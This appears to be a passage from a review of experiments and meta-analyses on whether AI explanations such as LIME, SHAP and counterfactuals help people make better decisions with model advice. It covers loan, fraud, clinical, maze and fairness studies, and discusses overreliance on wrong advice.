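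The result assumes that the person can see every feature the model uses. If the model uses bank transactions that the officer can't see, its explanation may give the officer new information.

### Three values of an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman define three quantities that researchers can estimate one after another. Suppose 70 of 100 loan applicants would repay, and every correct decision counts equally.

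The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from looking at individual cases. Approving everyone gets 70 decisions right, so if an ideal reasoner who read the files would get 85 right, the theoretical value is 15. This number doesn't depend on the explanation. If it were close to zero, lending would be a poor task for testing explanations, because even perfect use of the files would barely improve decisions.

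The human-complementary value is the part that people's own decisions don't capture. The researchers record what officers decide without explanations, then calculate how well an ideal reasoner could score using only those decisions. If that score is 78, then 7 of the 15 points can still be gained.

The behavioural value is how much explanations change officers' results. The researchers measure it by randomly assigning officers to see explanations or not and comparing the two groups. If officers get 75 right without explanations and 77 with them, the behavioural value is 2.

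A gain of 2 is a substantial part of the 7 still available, although it is small relative to all 100 decisions. If only 2 had been available, a better design could not have raised the gain much further.

### Two earlier experiments reanalysed

Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied these measures to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan (2019), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The table shows how much explanations changed accuracy:

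| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | |

People were poor at spotting fake reviews, and their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so explanations had a lot of room to help. On the book and beer reviews, nearly all the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked. Guo, Ustun and Hullman say that researchers could have predicted the disappointing result by checking for this before running the experiment.

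This prediction was made after the results were known, and it is based on only two experiments. The check measures what an explanation alone reveals about the answer, but under the framework, an explanation can also help by drawing attention to something in the text. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation will fail.

The random highlights carried no information about the reviews, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points. The 2024 reanalysis by Guo, Wu and colleagues suggests why. The model was so much better than people at this task that, in every condition, they would have done better by always accepting its answer. People also accepted its advice more often when they saw random highlights than when they saw its answer alone, and more often still with real highlights. When the model is much better than the person, anything that makes its advice more persuasive will improve decisions.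 A positive behavioural value therefore doesn't prove that people understood the explanation.

### What explanations add to advice on average

Experiments differ in their tasks, models and participants, so researchers also pool them in meta-analyses, which average many results and give more weight to the precise ones. They express each difference between groups in standard deviations so that results from different tests can be compared. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 is 6 points and an effect of 0.1 is about 1 point.

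*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies in which people chose from a fixed set of answers. The comparison of explained advice with no advice included about 4,600 participants, and the comparison of explained advice with unexplained advice included about 7,700.

| Comparison | Effect on accuracy (standard deviations) | Statistically significant |
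|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | Yes |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.09 | Yes |
| The same, studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | No |
| The same, studies with some concerns | 0.11 | Yes |
| The same, studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | Yes |

Most of the benefit of explained advice thus comes from the advice itself. The 95% interval for the effect that explanations add is 0.01 to 0.16, so even the upper limit is small.

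The more rigorous studies found a smaller benefit from explanations. Haag rated studies as being at higher risk of bias if, for example, they didn't report how people were assigned to groups or dropped more than a tenth of participants from the analysis. Only four studies were at high risk, but excluding them lowers the average effect to 0.07, which is no longer significant. The interval for the low-risk studies runs from −0.04 to 0.14, which is consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

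The type of explanation made no clear difference. Compared with unexplained advice, attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02. Only the effect of attributions was significantly above zero, but the three effects didn't differ significantly from one another. The interval for counterfactuals was wide (−0.26 to 0.21).

When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average effect was still only 0.10. This fits better with explanations producing small gains in most of these experiments than with large gains in some settings cancelling out large losses in others. Haag leans towards the second interpretation, however, and calls the effect of explanations highly contingent on the setting.

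The meta-analysis leaves out studies in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so it can't show whether explanations help people learn. It also covers only accuracy, but an applicant may want an explanation in order to contest a refusal, whether or not it helped the officer make a better decision.

### When people make the model's decisions worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported how well people and the AI did separately and together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, though there were signs that favourable results for this comparison were more likely to be published. It did 0.23 standard deviations worse on a harder test, which compared it with whichever of the person or the AI did better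 alone.

The same is true of the officer in the 100-case example, who made 68 right decisions with the model's help, compared with 60 for the officer alone and 70 for the model alone. In most of the experiments, a person made the final decision and could reject right advice as well as wrong advice.

The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments:

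| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a person and an AI together will more often do worse than the better of the two alone as models improve, because the AI will outperform the person on more tasks.

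Whether a study provided explanations or showed the AI's confidence made no significant difference to its results. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on how to divide a task so that the person and the AI each do the part they are better at. Only three of the experiments had assigned separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but far too uncertain to show whether dividing tasks this way helps.

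### Outcome feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session without practice and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

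Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same data according to whether people received explanations and feedback. The figures compare the combination with the better of the person and the AI:

| Studies with explanations | Number of results | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

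In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether the AI is reliable. For example, a loan officer may need to see outcomes to notice that the model is usually wrong when the longest bar on the chart is "this branch", and to start overruling it in those cases.

The evidence is correlational, because none of the studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. Studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that are easier to learn or tasks on which people were already better than the AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues had found that this second difference matters a great deal. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times, each time accounting for one other characteristic of the studies, and the direction of the effect stayed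 the same. This makes it less likely that such differences account for the effect, but it can't rule out unrecorded differences or several acting together. The interval for explanations with feedback also includes zero, so the data don't establish that a person and an AI working together under these conditions outperform the better of the two alone.

Even if feedback causes the improvement, lenders can't easily provide it. They have to wait to see whether a borrower repays, and they never learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could instead train officers on old loans with known outcomes, though these would include only applicants it had accepted.

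### Explanations and trust

Explanations seem to affect trust more than they affect accuracy. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it, so explainability accounted for about 4% of the variation in trust. The results varied a lot between studies.

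In an experiment with two equal groups, a correlation of 0.2 would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. That is more than four times Haag's figure for the accuracy gained from explanations. The comparison is rough because the two meta-analyses cover different studies, and Atf and Lewis combined very different kinds of explanation. But it suggests that a designer who tests explanations with a trust questionnaire will often see an improvement when a test of decisions would show almost none.

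Two thirds of the 90 studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. The pooled correlation doesn't measure whether the systems deserved more trust. Atf and Lewis warn against treating trust as the goal and recommend making systems more trustworthy instead.

### AI models as stand-ins for participants

If the real benefit of explanations is around 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations, experiments need many participants to detect it. An experiment would need roughly 3,000 people, split into two equal groups, for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.1. If AI models could replace participants, at least in early tests, researchers would save a great deal of money.

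In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 AI models adapted versions of five studies originally run with people. The studies covered improving a model, teaching, reliance on advice, advice to rejected loan applicants, and film recommendations. The main test was whether the AI models ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people had. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 across all models and studies, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

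In the reliance study, people had classified adults' incomes most accurately when AI advice came with similar examples, less accurately without any AI, and least accurately when the advice came with attributions. Each of 14 AI models read five solved cases and then classified many new ones under the same three conditions. Four models reproduced the human order, and all 14 correlated positively with it.

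This evidence is weaker than it sounds because three conditions have only six possible orders, and half of those correlate positively with the right one. Nine models scored 0.5, which means they swapped two neighbouring conditions. Agreement among all 14 is unlikely to be pure luck, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes.

A second reliance task, which used short biographies, failed because the AI models did so well without advice that explanations could add little. In the study on improving a model, the rankings from two Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 with the human ranking. The loan study tested whether the models were less willing to follow advice that required bigger changes, as people had been, and all 14 were. It did not compare the models' answers with a human ranking of explanations.

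Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI participants alongside tests with people, not in place of them. An AI model's predictions of how well people will do with each explanation can all be wrong and still rank the explanations correctly, as long as the errors differ by less than the human results do. When the human results differ as little as Haag found between explained and unexplained advice, even a small difference in errors could reverse the ranking.

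## When explanations help people reject wrong advice, and when they do not

In the example of 100 loan applications, explanations led to as many bad switches as good ones, so accuracy stayed the same. To find out whether real explanations do this, researchers have to look at right and wrong advice separately, and use a model that isn't so good that people should always follow it.

### A model no better than its users

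*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's decisions, including one on loan defaults. In those studies, the model alone did better than the people it was helping.

For their own experiments, the researchers chose cases on which the model and unaided people were about equally accurate. People judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the admission test questions. In pilot tests, people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the admission test questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 who passed a screening test completed each version of each task.

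Some people worked alone, some saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. LIME highlighted influential words in the reviews. No automatic method of the time gave reasonable explanations for the law questions, so the researchers wrote short arguments for each answer.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% working alone, 89% with the recommendation and its confidence, and 88% when highlights also explained the recommended answer. Adding explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and law questions, however, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the recommendation was right and lowered it when the recommendation was wrong.

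The book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could classify these reviews correctly on their own, so the model's mistakes were easy to see. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the model less.

### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people follow wrong advice when checking it takes too much effort. A person can solve the task alone, use the explanation to check the advice, or accept the advice with almost no effort. On a reading question, working through the model's written argument takes about as much effort as answering the question, so many people accept the advice without doing either. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance when it makes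 checking the advice take much less effort than solving the task unaided.

Suppose a loan officer needs ten minutes to review a file, and a model recommends refusing the loan because the applicant's debts are too high. If the explanation lists the debts, the officer can see within seconds that the bank has entered one of them twice. If it shows attributions for twelve features, the officer may need most of the ten minutes to decide whether they make sense, and is more likely to accept the recommendation.

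The reward for a right answer also affects whether people check the advice. If the advice is wrong one time in five and a right answer earns 50 cents, a check that always finds the right answer is worth an average of 10 cents per case. If a right answer earns one cent, the check is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother to do it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five experiments with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% people scored alone in a pilot. Some people also saw an explanation, which was the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the recommended exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

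- On mazes 10 or 25 squares wide, the highlighted path didn't measurably reduce overreliance. The researchers had expected a benefit on the medium mazes too, but it appeared only on those 50 squares wide, where people also became more accurate.
- Written directions ("left, up, right") led to more overreliance than highlights on both medium and large mazes. They were no better than giving no explanation.
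- When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody followed the wrong advice, although only 15 people saw this version.
- People followed wrong advice less often when a right answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

In the remaining experiment, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to check, and on explanations for harder mazes.

The colour change would be hard to copy in practice, because software that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the wrong exit without a person's help. A highlighted path is also an unusually strong explanation, because if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit must be right. A SHAP chart can't prove to a loan officer that a model's advice is right.

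### Long tasks and ambiguous tasks

Explanations helped with the hardest mazes, but in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations helped only with easy decisions. The 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All of them saw a model's answer, and 97 also saw LIME highlights of the words that counted most for and against it.

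The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they worked without the AI:

difficulty = 1 − (share choosing the most popular answer − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is the share each profession would get if people guessed at random. If 84% of people choose the same profession, the difficulty is 0.2, and if 60% do, it is 0.5. The 14 biographies that the model got wrong ranged in difficulty from 0.1 to 0.66. On the hardest, fewer than half of the participants chose the same profession.

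On the easiest biographies, people who saw highlights followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the answer. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies those with highlights followed wrong advice slightly more often. The trend was statistically significant for agreement with the model (p = 0.039), but the matching trend for accuracy was not (p = 0.118). Even on easy biographies with highlights, people did worse after seeing wrong advice than with no AI.

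The two studies' results are compatible because their tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a long time to search, but it has one right exit, and anyone can see when a line crosses a wall. An ambiguous biography is hard because two professions fit it, not because it is longer than a clear one, and highlighting "patients" and "university" doesn't show which profession is right. As Zhang and colleagues put it, people who are unsure of the answer have no reference to check the AI against.

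| Task | Solving it alone | Checking the advice with the explanation | Effect on following wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Quick | Quick | None detected |
| Large maze, highlighted path | Slow | Quick | Less |
| Large maze, written directions | Slow | Slow | None detected |
| Clear biography | Quick | Quick | Less |
| Ambiguous biography | Uncertain | Uncertain | No reduction |

The small mazes and the clear biographies still gave different results. This may be because people rarely followed wrong advice on the small mazes even without an explanation, so an explanation had little to improve. On the biographies, wrong answers from the model misled people even in the clearest cases.

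The book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment fit this pattern, since people could recognise most of the model's mistakes on them. Lending involves both kinds of difficulty. Finding a debt that the bank has counted twice is like solving a large maze, and a good explanation can make it quick. Judging whether a borderline applicant will repay is more like classifying an ambiguous biography.

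### Loans, car prices and unread explanations

On this account, attributions should help little with loan decisions, and Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, found no benefit from them that met the study's threshold for significance. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan requests, either without AI, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and one of four kinds of explanation. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01. Both attributions (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) missed that threshold.

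Taken together, the estimates from an exploratory analysis imply that counterfactuals multiplied the odds of a right decision by about 2.4 when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Cau and Spano instead stress that counterfactuals increased reliance on correct predictions. If counterfactuals do help people catch mistakes, it may be because they are easier to challenge. A loan officer who reads that the model would have approved a slightly smaller loan can ask whether such a small change should matter. However, people found counterfactuals harder to understand than attributions.

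Attributions may also change how people see the system, which can make them check its answers less carefully. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants first answered without help, then saw a model's answer and could change their own. About half also saw a SHAP chart. The model was 98% accurate on its test data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes.

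People who saw SHAP charts rated the system as more transparent. People who found it more transparent were more likely to switch to the model's answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. For wrong advice, the researchers split this link into three parts:

| Route from perceived transparency to following wrong advice | Strength |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
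| Through holding the system more responsible for the decision | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Seeing how the model worked thus seemed to make people more critical, but also to make them trust the model more and feel less responsible. Only the explanations were assigned at random. People reported their trust and sense of responsibility afterwards, so the links involving them are correlations. The charts had only a modest effect on perceived transparency (0.192), so their implied effect on following wrong advice is much smaller than 0.173.

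An explanation can't help people who don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first alone and then with an AI's answer. In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% didn't follow the instruction.

This probably overstates how many people ignored explanations in general. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everybody's first answer. Some people may also have read the instruction but refused to give an answer they knew was wrong. Still, people spent about half as long on advice that agreed with them as on advice that didn't. If loan officers do the same, they will rarely notice a bad reason behind a decision they already favour.

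When the AI's answer differed from their own, people switched to it in 48% of the cases where it was right and 34% of those where it was wrong. Written explanations made people with no experience of AI much more willing to switch, but hardly more selective. They switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. For people with experience of AI, the figures were 51% and 37%.

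### Fraud analysts

Professionals who do a task every day might use explanations better. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested this with three experienced fraud analysts and 1,300 real payments to an online retailer. The company's model was uncertain about all of these payments, and analysts normally review such payments by hand. Half of the payments were fraudulent.

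The analysts first saw only the details of each payment, then the details and the model's score, and finally the details, the score and an explanation. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. All of them used the same layout and showed the six features that had contributed most.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Average time (seconds) |
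|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy almost to chance. Adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy, but none of these gains was statistically significant, and the analysts never did better than with the details alone.

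All three analysts started without the score and finished with explanations, so practice could account for some of the extra speed. With so few analysts, one person's habits could also affect the results a lot. Accuracy was low partly because the analysts caught only 25% to 36% of the frauds. They may have expected fraud to be rarer than it was in the experiment.

The analysts' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. They rated TreeInterpreter most favourably, although they were less accurate with it than with the other two methods. They were least likely to say that LIME had helped them decide faster. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of them.

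*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports on a later study with the same company, Feedzai, and the same three methods, in which none of the methods improved analysts' decisions compared with showing the model's prediction alone. The payments in the first study were cases where the model's prediction was uncertain, so they may resemble the ambiguous biographies more than the mazes. An analyst can learn from a list of features why the score is high without learning whether the customer is honest.

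### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether explanations protect patients from a bad model. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, some with a standard model and some with a deliberately biased model. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmap explanations.

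| Advice | Change in accuracy without explanations (points) | Change in accuracy with explanations (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The changes are relative to the clinicians' unaided accuracy of 73.0%. Explanations reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the biased model by about two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians may not have been able to tell from a heatmap that the model was relying on something irrelevant, or they may have noticed and still followed its advice.

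Later clinical research has not settled the question. Most of the newer studies described in earlier sections measured how clinicians rated explanations or whether they accepted advice. Fredriksdotter and colleagues' small sepsis experiment included wrong recommendations, but it had no group that saw advice without an explanation.

### Whether explanations make decisions fairer

Wrong recommendations do more damage when the model repeatedly makes the same mistake about one group of people. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl studied this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). People predicted occupations from short biographies, using an AI's advice and explanations that highlighted words in the text.

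The explanations' effect on fairness depended on which words they highlighted. When the highlighted words revealed the person's gender and had nothing to do with the job, people overruled more of the recommendations that followed gender stereotypes. When the words looked relevant to the job, people tended to accept the AI's stereotyped mistakes. The explanations didn't help people tell right recommendations from wrong ones in either case.

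An explanation can therefore make decisions look fairer without improving anyone's judgement. This also adds to the concern that loan officers will miss a model's bias when the chart shows only a proxy, such as occupation or postcode.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), a later study, reached a more hopeful conclusion. In it, 48 Americans decided whether to grant parole. The researchers took profiles from the COMPAS data and assigned copies of each criminal record to Black and white men and women, so that no group had worse records than another. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was against one ethnic group.

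The researchers measured bias as the gap between each person's results for the two groups, ignoring its direction:

| | Alone | With advice | With advice and fairness chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Gap in accuracy by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap in accuracy by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |

The gaps narrowed a lot, but the number of decisions per person may explain this. Someone who makes eight decisions judges only four people of each race, so one lucky guess changes a group's accuracy by 25 points. If judges had no bias and were right 60% of the time on everyone, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 27 points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. These figures are close to those in the table. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found that the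 different numbers of decisions had no significant effect, but this calculation suggests that the whole improvement could be an artefact.

The advice and the charts were simulated and balanced, so neither could help people predict who would reoffend. People agreed with the AI about equally often with and without the charts.

The two studies differ in their explanations as well as their results. The biography experiment explained individual predictions, and people had to work out for themselves whether the highlighted words suggested bias. The parole experiment charted the size and direction of the AI's supposed bias, which should be easier to use. Participants identified the size 65% of the time and the direction 60% of the time. A fair test of such charts would use a real model with a known bias and give everyone the same number of cases.

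### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce overreliance is to have people decide before they see the advice, which seemed to help in the apartment-price experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues tested this and other designs that make people think before accepting advice, such as making them wait for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they also followed right advice less often. They performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

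Other studies also found mixed results. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* cites one in which people who decided before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less, and another in which deciding first improved the final decisions. In its own data, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to change it, which helps if that answer was right but makes a mistake harder to correct. Before requiring officers to record their own decision first, a lender should therefore measure how often they accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

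### Showing uncertainty and arguing both sides

Showing the model's confidence can direct people's attention to the cases that need checking. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the model made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, and seven were among the 25 on which it was least confident, so people could have caught nearly all the mistakes by checking only those 25. Adding explanations gave no measurable benefit beyond showing confidence.

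Confidence figures only help if they are accurate. Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's raw figures because they poorly matched how often it was right. In Cau and Spano's loan experiment, high displayed confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 3.4, and people reported less mental effort. Overstated confidence would therefore discourage people from checking answers that need it. Even when the figures are accurate, people can't tell from them alone which high-confidence answers are wrong.

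Bansal and colleagues also tried giving people evidence for two answers. For a review, the screen highlighted positive words in one colour and negative words in another, so that a reader who saw a cheerful opening would also notice a complaint at the end. In the pilot, people who saw both sides followed wrong advice less often than people who saw only the reasons for the recommended answer, but did slightly worse overall.

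The researchers then combined the two designs, showing only the case for the recommendation when the model was confident and both sides when it wasn't. This made people agree with the model less often when it was unsure, as intended, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. People who doubt the model still have to find the right answer themselves. Explanations written by a person didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although on the beer reviews 70% of people who saw them found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the model's confidence.

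### Helping with the task instead of explaining the model

If people can't check a model's reasons, software can instead point them to evidence about the case. Chen and Talwalkar describe an experiment based on a simplified version of how conference organisers match submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Participants had to find the article in a shortlist that matched a summary. Highlights from popular explanation methods made them more confident but significantly less accurate.

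The researchers then highlighted the passages in each article that were most similar to the summary. These highlights did not show how the model had ranked the articles, but they made it easier to compare the articles with the summary. People did better with them than with the model's scores alone or with the ordinary explanations. One ordinary method missed a phrase about rising river levels, the detail that distinguished the right article from the others.

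Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar approach for hard decisions, and cite work on showing doctors relevant medical literature beside a recommendation. A lender could likewise show the loan officer where an applicant's bank statements disagree with the application form. The officer could check each discrepancy against the documents without knowing how the model had used it.
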